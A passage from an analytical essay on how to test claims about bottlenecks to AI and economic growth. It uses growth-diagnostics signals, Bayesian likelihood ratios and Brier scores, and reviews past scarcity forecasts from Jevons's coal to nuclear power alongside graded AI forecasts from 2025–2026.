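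This multiplier is the shadow price, which is what one more unit of a scarce input is worth to its users. In the bakery whose oven limits sales, oven space for one more loaf is worth the profit on that loaf. An extra baker is worth nothing there but would still earn a wage, so shadow prices can differ widely from market prices.

Brazil and El Salvador show why the quantity of an input is a poor guide to whether it is the bottleneck. Both countries saved and invested little in the 1990s and grew slowly, but a shortage of savings was holding back only Brazil. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was above 30 per cent after inflation, and its foreign debt had reached 460 per cent of its exports. In El Salvador, banks had more money to lend than borrowers wanted, and their lending rates were the lowest among 16 Latin American countries. When emigrants sent home much more money than before,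 domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise.

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned this reasoning into a general method, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) explains the method's four signals using education and skills. Rodrik (2013) summarizes the logic in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*: "If story A is correct, signals x, y, z must be present". Each signal has an equivalent for AI, and each can mislead.

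If an input binds, its shadow price is high, so users should be willing to pay a lot for more of it. For AI, the relevant prices include the hourly rent for an advanced chip, the price of memory, and the premium on land that already has a grid connection.

A regulated price can hide scarcity. Santos and Hani give the example of subsidised electricity tariffs, which are low even in countries with power cuts. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA does not yet find a clear relationship between growth in data-centre capacity and electricity prices. That is weak evidence of slack, because an electricity tariff is not the price of a new connection. Where operators cannot outbid one another for a connection, scarcity lengthens the queue instead. The amount operators pay to skip the queue would be a better measure of scarcity.

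A price can also rise because demand has jumped. Rodrik separates the two cases by looking at price and quantity: both rise when demand grows, but when supply shrinks, the price rises and the quantity falls. If memory chips become more expensive while factories ship more of them every quarter, memory is scarce but supply is responding. That supports the claim that memory adds cost or delay, and counts against the claim that it sets a limit.

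If an input is a bottleneck, more of it should bring more output or investment. Ghana and Thailand both expanded schooling greatly, Ghana more so. Growth accelerated in Thailand, but income per person stagnated in Ghana for decades, so a lack of schooling was probably not what held Ghana back. The equivalent test for AI is whether output or investment rises when a region gains a new transmission line, a laboratory obtains a new collection of medical records, or a regulator approves a product.

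Thailand also shows how this signal misleads. Its growth took off while Japanese manufacturers were moving many factories there, so schooling may have contributed little. Transmission lines have the same problem, since utilities tend to build them where they already expect data centres. A better test would be a grid connection that became available for an unrelated reason, such as the closure of an aluminium smelter. A check made twelve months after the line opens will probably find no effect, because a data centre takes years to build, just as more schooling takes one or two decades to change a workforce.

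When a suspected bottleneck eases, a lack of growth is usually more informative than growth. Growth can have several causes, but easing a binding constraint should produce at least some. The response can still be small if another constraint binds soon after, as with the bakery's second oven.

People who face a binding constraint spend money to get round it, so such spending can be a sign that a constraint binds. Panama relaxed its rules on foreign workers from 2006, and by 2010 foreigners earned 47 per cent more than comparable Panamanians, which suggests that firms badly needed their skills. In AI, Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its own sites, according to TechRadar. Companies that design their own chips may be bypassing a chip shortage, and employees who use chatbots without permission may be bypassing slow managers.

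Firms can have other reasons for the same behaviour. By 2017, 74 per cent of firms in Ecuador trained their workers, the third-highest share in the world, yet fewer than 5 per cent called a poorly educated workforce a major obstacle. Similarly, an operator might buy turbines to protect itself against future price rises. A bypass that works is evidence against a limit, because it shows that money can overcome the shortage, so Anthropic's turbines fit the cost claim better than the limit claim. But a bypass can face its own shortage, and Tom's Hardware reports that turbine blades are scarce.

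If an input is a bottleneck, activities that need little of it should do better than activities that need a lot. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Ricardo Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses are rare, which suggests that water limits animal life there. In South Africa, industries that rely on skilled workers contribute less to exports than such industries do in Colombia, Mexico or Indonesia, although South Africa has more human capital than any of those countries. Santos and Hani take this as a sign that skills are a constraint.

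For electricity, one might compare short text answers, which use little computing, with generated video, which uses a lot. If electricity is the bottleneck, text generation should grow faster than video generation, and use should shift from large models to small ones. For institutional adoption, one might compare software firms, which face few rules, with hospitals, which face many.

Groups that differ in one way usually differ in others. The apartheid government subsidised capital for decades, which would favour South Africa's capital-intensive exporters even if skilled workers were plentiful. Software firms may use more AI than hospitals because models write code well, not because the firms face fewer rules.

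The camel example also shows a problem with surveys. Rodrik warned that asking successful firms about their main problems can mislead, because those firms succeeded by needing little of whatever is scarce. Hahn replied that a camel in a desert would still worry about water, and suggested that the constraints on existing firms may differ from those that stop new firms from starting. A survey on data centres would therefore need to include developers who cancelled projects as well as those who finished them.

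### Combining the signals

The four signals will often disagree, so a forecaster can weigh each one by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster converts the initial probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio for each observation, and converts the result back into a probability.

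Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 per cent probability that grid connections are the binding constraint on American data centres. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Observation | Probability if connections bind | Probability if they do not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay a large premium for connected sites | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Operators install their own generators | 50% | 25% | 2 |
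| AI video grows as fast as AI text | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

A probability of 30 per cent is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The ratios multiply to 3, and multiplying the odds by 3 gives 1.29, a probability of 56 per cent.

This calculation assumes that each observation is separate evidence. But a rush of orders for new data centres could produce both the premium and the generators. Once the forecaster knows about the rush and the premium, the generators are equally likely whether or not connections bind, so their ratio is 1 instead of 2. The combined ratio is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which gives odds of 0.64 and a probability of 39 per cent. Counting one event twice had made the claim appear more likely than not. If the generators carry some new information, with a ratio of 1.5, the probability is 49 per cent.

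The final probability also depends on the starting probability. With the same combined ratio of 3, a sceptic who starts at 10 per cent ends at 25 per cent, while someone who starts at 60 per cent ends at 82 per cent. They still disagree, but they can argue about the ratios, which concern evidence, separately from their starting beliefs.

Avinash Dixit (2007) applied this rule to failing economies in *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*. To be nearly sure of a cause, he explains, one needs evidence that is very likely under that cause and very unlikely under every other. This evidence is usually a cluster of symptoms, which he calls a syndrome. The claim that connections do not bind covers several alternatives, including a shortage of chips and a lack of customers. Premiums and generators can occur under more than one of these, but chips sitting in warehouses while finished buildings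 wait for electricity would be unlikely under any of them.

Suppose the chance of finding such idle chips is 40 per cent if connections bind and 4 per cent if they don't. Finding them has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability from 30 to 81 per cent, more than the three weaker signals together. Finding none after a proper search has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.96, or 0.63, and lowers the probability to 21 per cent. Anyone who would count idle chips as evidence for the claim also has to count their absence as evidence against it.

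The multiplication is exact, but the ratios are judgements that vary with the model of the economy. Rodrik concedes that the signals depend on the model and that nobody can be certain of having found the binding constraint. He sees the dependence on a model as an advantage, because it forces people to state which one they are using.

### Scoring dated forecasts

Once a claim has a date and a probability, the Brier score measures how accurate the forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. His original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so published scores can be compared only if they use the same version.

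A forecaster who gives the delay claim a 70 per cent probability scores 0.3², or 0.09, if the claim comes true and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The score rewards people for reporting what they believe. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says so will score 0.21 on average. One who exaggerates to 90 per cent will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who says 50 per cent every time.

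The table compares two people who gave the three claims different probabilities, in a case where the delay and cost claims come true and the limit claim does not.

| Claim | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's score | Forecaster B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | true | 70% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Cost | true | 40% | 0.36 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Limit | false | 5% | 0.00 | 1% | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | | 0.27 |

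A did better, but three claims are far too few to show that A is the better forecaster, especially when all three depend on the same grid. A's average was also helped by the limit claim, which both thought very unlikely. Someone can get an excellent score by forecasting only that absurd things will not happen. Scores are therefore most useful when people answer the same questions and their scores are compared with that of a simple rule applied to those questions, such as assuming that the current trend continues.

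The delay claim will not be settled until the end of 2034, so a forecaster who wants to learn something sooner should add claims that can be checked earlier. If capacity grows evenly towards the IEA's figure, it will be near 150 gigawatts at the end of 2027. If it grows at half that pace, it will be near 135. A claim that capacity will be below 140 gigawatts at the end of 2027 is therefore a reasonable early test.

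### Common escapes

The simplest way to protect a claim from contrary evidence is to leave out the date. "Organisations will take time to adapt" is true of every technology and fits a delay of two years as well as one of thirty. Leaving out the baseline makes a claim just as hard to test. Nobody can check the claim that AI would have grown faster with more data unless it includes the growth rate expected with that data.

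A forecaster can also name a new bottleneck whenever the old one eases. In June 2026 Hilotin published *AI’s biggest bottleneck is no longer chips — it is electricity*. A few weeks later Soto and colleagues wrote that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, was becoming a binding constraint. By November TechRadar reported that component shortages should ease by late 2027 or early 2028 and that power could halt construction by 2030. A forecaster who accepted each claim in turn would always have had a bottleneck to cite.

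A forecaster can have good reason to name a new bottleneck, because relieving one constraint exposes the next. In the 2005 paper, Hausmann and colleagues describe how the Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, then fell into a banking crisis in 2002. They think growth had raised the shadow price of the country's weak institutions until these were at risk of becoming the binding constraint. A fair test scores the first claim as it was stated, even if it failed, and gives the second claim its own quantity and date. A forecaster who expects a succession of bottlenecks can instead make a claim about the total, for example that world data-centre capacity will stay below 300 gigawatts until 2032 whichever input is scarce.

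"Eventually" is harder to deal with, because it can be part of a serious theory. In Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not people keep a few tasks forever, so this decade's GDP cannot test a claim that weak links will eventually limit growth. Forecasters can still look for something the theory implies sooner, such as a rising share of spending on the tasks that machines cannot do.

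### Claims that no bottleneck will matter

"Markets will find a way round any shortage" has the same defects as "power will hold back AI". If growth stays low, the speaker can reply that the market needs more time. Optimists with a formal model often do better. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario and GATE's default run both give growth rates for particular years, so both can be proved wrong, and GATE's figure for 2027 almost certainly will be. Some optimists also state their uncertainty. According to Discover Magazine, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly cause explosive growth, but that high confidence in this was unwarranted.

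The same six decisions apply to optimistic claims, with the signs reversed. An optimist about memory chips could claim that the Bank of Korea's export price index for them will be lower at the end of 2028 than in mid-2026, while large technology firms' capital spending is at least as high. The spending condition is needed because a collapse in AI investment would also lower memory prices. The claim fails if memory still costs more at the end of 2028 than in mid-2026. An optimist about growth needs to give a figure for GDP or productivity, and AI Frontiers lists further indicators, including wages and patents, that could separate optimistic forecasts from sceptical ones.

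Optimists also make claims that are too open-ended to test. One is that productivity gains lag behind investment. Soto and colleagues point out that this happened with earlier general-purpose technologies, so weak productivity figures in 2026 do not rule out large gains later. The argument is sound, but a forecaster who relies on it should say by what year the lag should end. Another claim is that GDP misses the benefits of AI. This may also be true, but it is testable only if the optimist names a measure that would capture them.

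The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies fixed rules to claims of explosive growth. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is approaching a "singularity", his term for growth that accelerates sharply once computing passes some threshold. The lab kept three of them and added others, for a total of twelve indicators. It dropped a rising ratio of capital to output because it could not say in advance which way the ratio should move. It also dropped the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is central to the bottleneck debate, because timely estimates are hard to maintain.

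The laboratory uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values expected for each indicator without a takeoff. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of that range is strong evidence of a takeoff, one between the 80th and 95th is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th counts against a takeoff. Currently, two indicators give strong evidence, three give mild evidence, and seven are neutral, including those for output, productivity and interest rates. The laboratory sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

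The simulations hold each indicator at its 2010 level, so an indicator that was already rising before modern AI can count as evidence for a takeoff. This weakens the evidence from the five of twelve indicators above the 80th percentile, even though chance alone would put only two or three there. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends. They would probably be high even if AI were having no effect, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1.

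## How past bottleneck forecasts turned out

A forecaster's final probability depends heavily on the starting probability, which was invented in the grid-connection example. Outcomes of earlier bottleneck warnings may provide a better starting point. They also show how long bottlenecks took to ease, which matters as much to a ten-year forecast as whether they eased.

For each past case, a forecaster can record what the author said would become scarce, by when and with what effect, then what happened and why. They should quote the prediction, because critics tend to restate a forecast in the form that is easiest to refute. Many famous forecasts include one claim about an input and another about the economy that uses it, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

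### Coal, metals and oil

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that if British coal output kept growing by 3.5 per cent a year, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961. He gave the figure to show that such growth could not last, but two royal commissions later read it as a prediction and criticised him because output fell short of it. According to Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011), he expected that miners would have to dig deeper, coal would become more expensive, and output would start to fall within a hundred years at most, or perhaps within one or two generations.

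Output followed the 3.5 per cent curve at first. According to *Quotes, data and comments*, it was 133 million tons in 1875, against 135 million on the curve. By 1889 it was 177 million against 219 million, and by 1903 it was 230 million against 355 million. Growth had slowed to about 2 per cent a year. Growth ended around the First World War, when output was about 300 million tons a year according to the blog Points of Inflection (2012). By 2012 output was about 20 million. Depletion was only part of the reason. Resilience also lists foreign competition, a lack of innovation in mining and political decisions.

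Jevons was much less accurate about the economy than about coal. He expected expensive coal to end Britain's industrial supremacy. Britain did fall behind, and by 1903 the United States was mining 319 million tons of coal, but British incomes kept growing through the twentieth century because oil replaced coal for many uses. Jevons's output forecast failed because he misjudged this one substitute. He knew about petroleum but dismissed it because he thought its supply was far more limited and uncertain than coal's.

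In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a bet about resource scarcity with a fixed end date and a measurable outcome. Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarce, and Simon expected people to find more of them or replace them. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the basket lost about 58 per cent of its value after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

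Simon's explanation fits some of the metals. Aluminium and plastic were replacing tin in packaging, and mining companies opened new deposits. But an international cartel had propped up the price of tin until the cartel collapsed in 1985, and commodity prices were generally high in 1980. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) replayed the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Prices over a single decade therefore reflect the business cycle as well as scarcity. A forecaster who uses today's chip prices this way should check whether the starting year was unusual.

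In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when American oil output would peak. He assumed that output over time would follow a bell-shaped curve whose area equals all the oil ever extracted. He forecast a peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. The extra third delayed the peak by only five years because output was growing so fast. American output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell to 5 million by 2008.

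High prices then made it worthwhile to drill sideways through shale and fracture the rock, which Hubbert had not allowed for. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018, 48 years later, and averaged about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Whether this refutes resource pessimism, as people commonly claim, depends on the forecast horizon. A forecast made in 1970 from Hubbert's curve would have correctly predicted lower American oil output in 1980, 1990 and 2000. Hubbert's forecast for the world was less accurate. He predicted a peak of about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000, but actual output that year was about twice as high and still rising.

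### Electricity for computers, and the chips themselves

In a 1999 Forbes article, *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet already used about 8 per cent of American electricity and wrote that computers and the internet could use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that this estimate of current use was about eight times too high. In 2011 Koomey estimated that data centres had used around 2 per cent of the country's electricity in 2010. Their share was still only about 5 per cent in 2025, after several years of heavy investment in AI.

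Huber and Mills extrapolated from a wrong starting figure and left out efficiency gains. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues found in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020) that the computing work done in the world's data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6 per cent. Each unit of work therefore needed about a sixth as much electricity. Part of the saving came from better processors, and part from moving work out of small, half-idle server rooms into large cloud facilities, a move firms can make only once.

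That relief held because computing work grew only about 26 per cent a year in those eight years, while efficiency improved by about 25 per cent a year. If work had grown by 50 per cent a year with the same efficiency gains, electricity use would have roughly quadrupled. Jevons had described the same problem in Britain, where better steam engines made steam power cheap enough for new users and coal use rose as a result.

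Engineers and journalists have predicted the end of progress in chips many times since Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. In 1999, Intel engineer Paul Packan gave one of the better-informed warnings, writing in *Science* that transistors smaller than about 100 nanometres faced problems with no known solutions. The insulating layer inside each transistor, for example, was becoming so thin that current leaked through it. Intel introduced a new insulating material in 2007 and a new, upright transistor shape a few years later.

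Transistor counts kept growing after 1999, partly because chips got larger. An Intel Pentium III from late 1999 had 28 million transistors on 106 square millimetres, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion on 814. The number of transistors therefore doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. Density rose about 370-fold, which is a doubling every 2.7 years, and the rest of the increase came from making the chip almost eight times larger.

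Progress also required more effort. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the report's terms, the limit claim was wrong but the cost claim was right. Heat did limit clock speed, which rose about fortyfold in desktop processors between 1994 and 2004, to 3.8 gigahertz, and has not even doubled since. Manufacturers got around this limit by running many slower processors side by side, the design AI chips rely on.

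### Factories, computers and reactors

The economic historian Paul David wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David pointed out that electricity had been just as slow. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until around 1920.

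The delay came from the need to rebuild factories. In a steam-powered mill, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The building was tall and narrow to keep the machines near the shaft. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and stop one without stopping the rest. This required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to build one while the old one still made money. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the growth in electric motors.

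David expected computers to follow the same course, and to some extent they did. American labour productivity grew about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for roughly two-thirds of the speed-up in the late 1990s. After 2004, growth fell back to near its old rate.

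Part of the delay may have been a wait for computers to become a larger share of the economy. In 1994 Oliner and Sichel showed that computers were only about 2 per cent of the capital stock, too little to move national productivity much however well firms used them. This effect is hard to separate from that of reorganisation in the aggregate figures, because investment and reorganisation happened together.

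Optimists about nuclear power ignored the bottleneck. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, hoped in 1954 for electricity "too cheap to meter", and in the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, when the country actually had 104. The US Energy Information Administration calculated in 1986 that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost on average about three times the original estimate. Regulators kept changing safety requirements during construction, and after 1973 demand for electricity grew less than half as fast as utilities had planned for. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. According to The Gradient, nuclear power's share of the world's energy has been stagnant since the 1990s.

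France's reactor programme shows that neither physics nor the supply of steel set the limit on nuclear power. The government standardised the design, and one state utility ordered dozens of reactors within about fifteen years. Those reactors now supply most of the country's electricity. But even France built only about a third of the 170 reactors it had planned by 2000.

### How the shortages ended

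| Case | Expectation | Outcome | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| British coal (1865) | Output falls within a century and Britain loses its industrial lead | Output peaked around 1913, and incomes kept growing | Oil, foreign coal, rising mining costs |
| Five metals (1980) | Higher real prices by 1990 | Prices fell 58% | New mines, substitutes, collapse of the tin cartel |
| American oil (1956) | Peak by about 1970 | Peak in 1970, new record in 2018 | High prices paid for shale drilling |
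| Electricity for computing (1999) | Half of the US grid within ten years | Data centres used about 2% in 2010 | Wrong starting figure, better efficiency |
| Chips (1999) | No known way below 100 nanometres | About 370 times the density by 2022 | New materials and designs, many more researchers |
| Electric factories | No dated forecast; power stations opened in the 1880s | Half of factory power by about 1920 | Owners had to rebuild |
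| Computers (1990) | Gains arrive after a long delay | Productivity growth doubled from 1995 to 2004 | Reorganisation and a growing stock of computers |
| American nuclear power (early 1970s) | About 1,000 reactors by 2000 | 104 | Cost, changing rules, weak demand |

Rising prices were the main reason shortages eased where sellers could supply more of the scarce good, or a close substitute, without anyone's permission, as with metals and shale oil. Sellers responded quickly when they needed only a known technique and an open market, and slowly when someone still had to invent the technique. Substitution also rescued whole economies more often than it rescued the industry the forecaster was writing about, such as British coal mining, which never recovered.

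In the last three rows, higher prices did little to relieve the shortages. A mill owner in 1900 could not get a building designed for motors faster than builders could put one up, however expensive steam power became, and most owners had good reasons to wait. Utilities could not get a safety licence sooner by offering more money. Time, organisational change and permission were scarce in these cases, and markets for them are poor or missing. Two of the forecasts that proved too pessimistic, on metals and on electricity for computing, concerned things that people buy and sell by the ton or the kilowatt-hour.

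The starting probability of a new bottleneck claim therefore depends on whether a substitute or a more efficient method already exists outside the laboratory, and on how long new supply takes compared with the forecast's horizon. If new chip supply takes several years to arrive, a forecast that chips will be scarce for two years can be right even though the same forecast for thirty years would be wrong. A shortage can also attract so much investment that it ends in a glut, as happened with railways and optical fibre.

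### Forgotten forecasts

The eight cases cannot give a base rate because they are famous, and most became famous because the forecast failed in an interesting way. Accurate forecasts, such as a utility correctly predicting that a substation will take four years, rarely attract attention. Some warnings are also forgotten. *From Jevons's Coal to Hubbert's Pimple* recounts that in 1789 the mineral surveyor John Williams asked what would become of Britain's new wealth when its coal ran out, and hardly anyone noticed. A list of coal forecasts that begins with Jevons therefore leaves out earlier warnings. A different set of eight cases could easily show most warnings coming true, or hardly any.

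Optimistic forecasts have failed too. The Gradient reports a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. By 2023, 27 of them had come due, and all 27 were wrong. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the technology was late rather than impossible. Forecasters are likely to underestimate bottlenecks if they consider only Ehrlich's lost bet, and to overestimate them if they consider only reactors and self-driving cars.

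Some warnings fail because people act on them. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat by the 1930s unless chemists learned to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to do it in 1909, and the German firm BASF opened a plant in 1913. The shortage had not come by the 1930s, but it would be odd to count Crookes as simply wrong, because he had named the remedy himself. Packan's article belongs partly in this group. For years the semiconductor industry published a shared roadmap that marked in red the targets with no known manufacturing method, so that researchers would work on them.

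A forecaster can handle this by writing the condition into the claim. Crookes's version would be that wheat runs short by 1931 if fertiliser still comes only from natural deposits. That claim is untested rather than false, because the condition was not met. But anyone whose warning fails can say afterwards that it prompted the solution, so there should be some evidence that the people who solved the problem had paid attention to the warning.

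### Scoring forecasts about AI

AI forecasting has several complete records, which are better evidence than the forecasts people happen to remember. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes roughly ten predictions each year and grades all of them a year later. By 2026 it had graded 69, of which 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. With half credit for partly right predictions, it scored 75 per cent on what companies and products would do, 44 per cent on hardware and 38 per cent on investment. The hardware score is based on eight predictions and the investment score on four, so changing a single grade would move either one a lot.

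Most of their misses were predictions that came true later than they expected. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that within a year somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training one model, which also happened later. They grade their own predictions, and they acknowledge that this makes the partial hits open to suspicion.

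In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, to predict 172 outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of these predictions. On four questions about AI's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent.

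All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Comparing the average probabilities makes the results 2.5 times more likely on the experts' view than on the superforecasters'. The fair ratio is much closer to that than to the roughly 65 that comes from multiplying the four pairs of probabilities, which treats the results as separate evidence.

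The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Software advanced faster than expected, while heavy equipment fell far short of expectations, as reactors did. This pattern is only suggestive, because just two of the technologies they forecast fell short.

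The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's answers did better than the individuals, but not better than the trend rule.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people forecast, at the start of 2025, the state of AI at the end of the year. The table compares some of their median answers with the results and adds later forecasts for 2026.

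| Measure | For | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
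| FrontierMath, Benjamin Todd's forecast | end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The benchmark forecasts for 2025 were fairly good. They were low for hacking partly because some respondents thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores, a small institutional bottleneck that never appeared. The main error was an underestimate of revenue. The survey's organisers had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent had in effect assumed 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40 per cent of the error, and the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

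Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she made the same mistake in her own entry. Her revenue guess of $17 billion was too low, and her guesses for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath were too high. She notes that this is the opposite of the common view that people underrate benchmarks and overrate usefulness. Her median forecast for the three companies' revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion, and two of them had almost reached it by July.

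Todd (2026) judges forecasters more harshly in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events that leaders predicted within six months typically took six to 18. Todd says his own forecasts were also too low. When he joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, and models passed that score before the end of 2025.

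He blames two errors for this. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also measured progress on a test by the points gained. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as one from 10 to 20, so a low score can be only a few doublings away from a high one.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, according to The Korea Times, OpenAI announced that its models had taken 88 hours to solve one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of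 2027.

"Almost everyone" needs qualification, though. The AI Digest respondents, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, were mostly young AI professionals who expected human-level machines soon. People with that outlook were likely to forecast well in a year of rapid progress. Within the group, however, Epoch AI found that those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

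*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is more aggressive than any of these. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and makes numerical predictions along the way. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Scores on software-bug benchmarks were well below the scenario's, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly above, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. The overall estimate would be 75 per cent if all 15 predictions were weighted equally, because seven of them are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

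In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, after dropping some expired predictions from the comparison. By then the leading company's revenue was far ahead of the scenario's forecast. Todd compares the $38 billion forecast for September 2026 with about $65 billion at Anthropic.

Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went further, drawing on work by the evaluation group METR. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its AI at about twice the historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed comes from AI itself. If that is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month figure is also very uncertain.

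Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such comparisons use the wrong data. Many rely on METR's measure of the longest task AI can complete, where length is the time the task would take a person. Naam argues that internal records from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter pieces of messy real work, and that at OpenAI the length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. Both sides could be right about their own measure, because a company can improve its models twice as fast while those models still fail at long jobs with unclear goals.

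### Which of these were bottleneck forecasts

Most of the forecasts in the table did not specify a scarce input. A benchmark forecast is about how good AI becomes at the tasks it already attempts, which is A in the production formula, whereas the weak-link argument is about σ and s. So people who underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath were wrong about AI, but their error is only indirect evidence against weak links. If capability grows faster than expected, AI may take over more tasks sooner, which would raise s.

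Revenue is a closer test, because customers have to want the product and find a way to use it. Anyone who expected slow organisations to hold back AI spending in 2025 should have forecast a low figure, and would have been wrong. The result is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because a hundred billion dollars is about 0.1 per cent of world output and a firm can pay for AI well before it reorganises any work. Todd also reports that AI assisted 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4 per cent.

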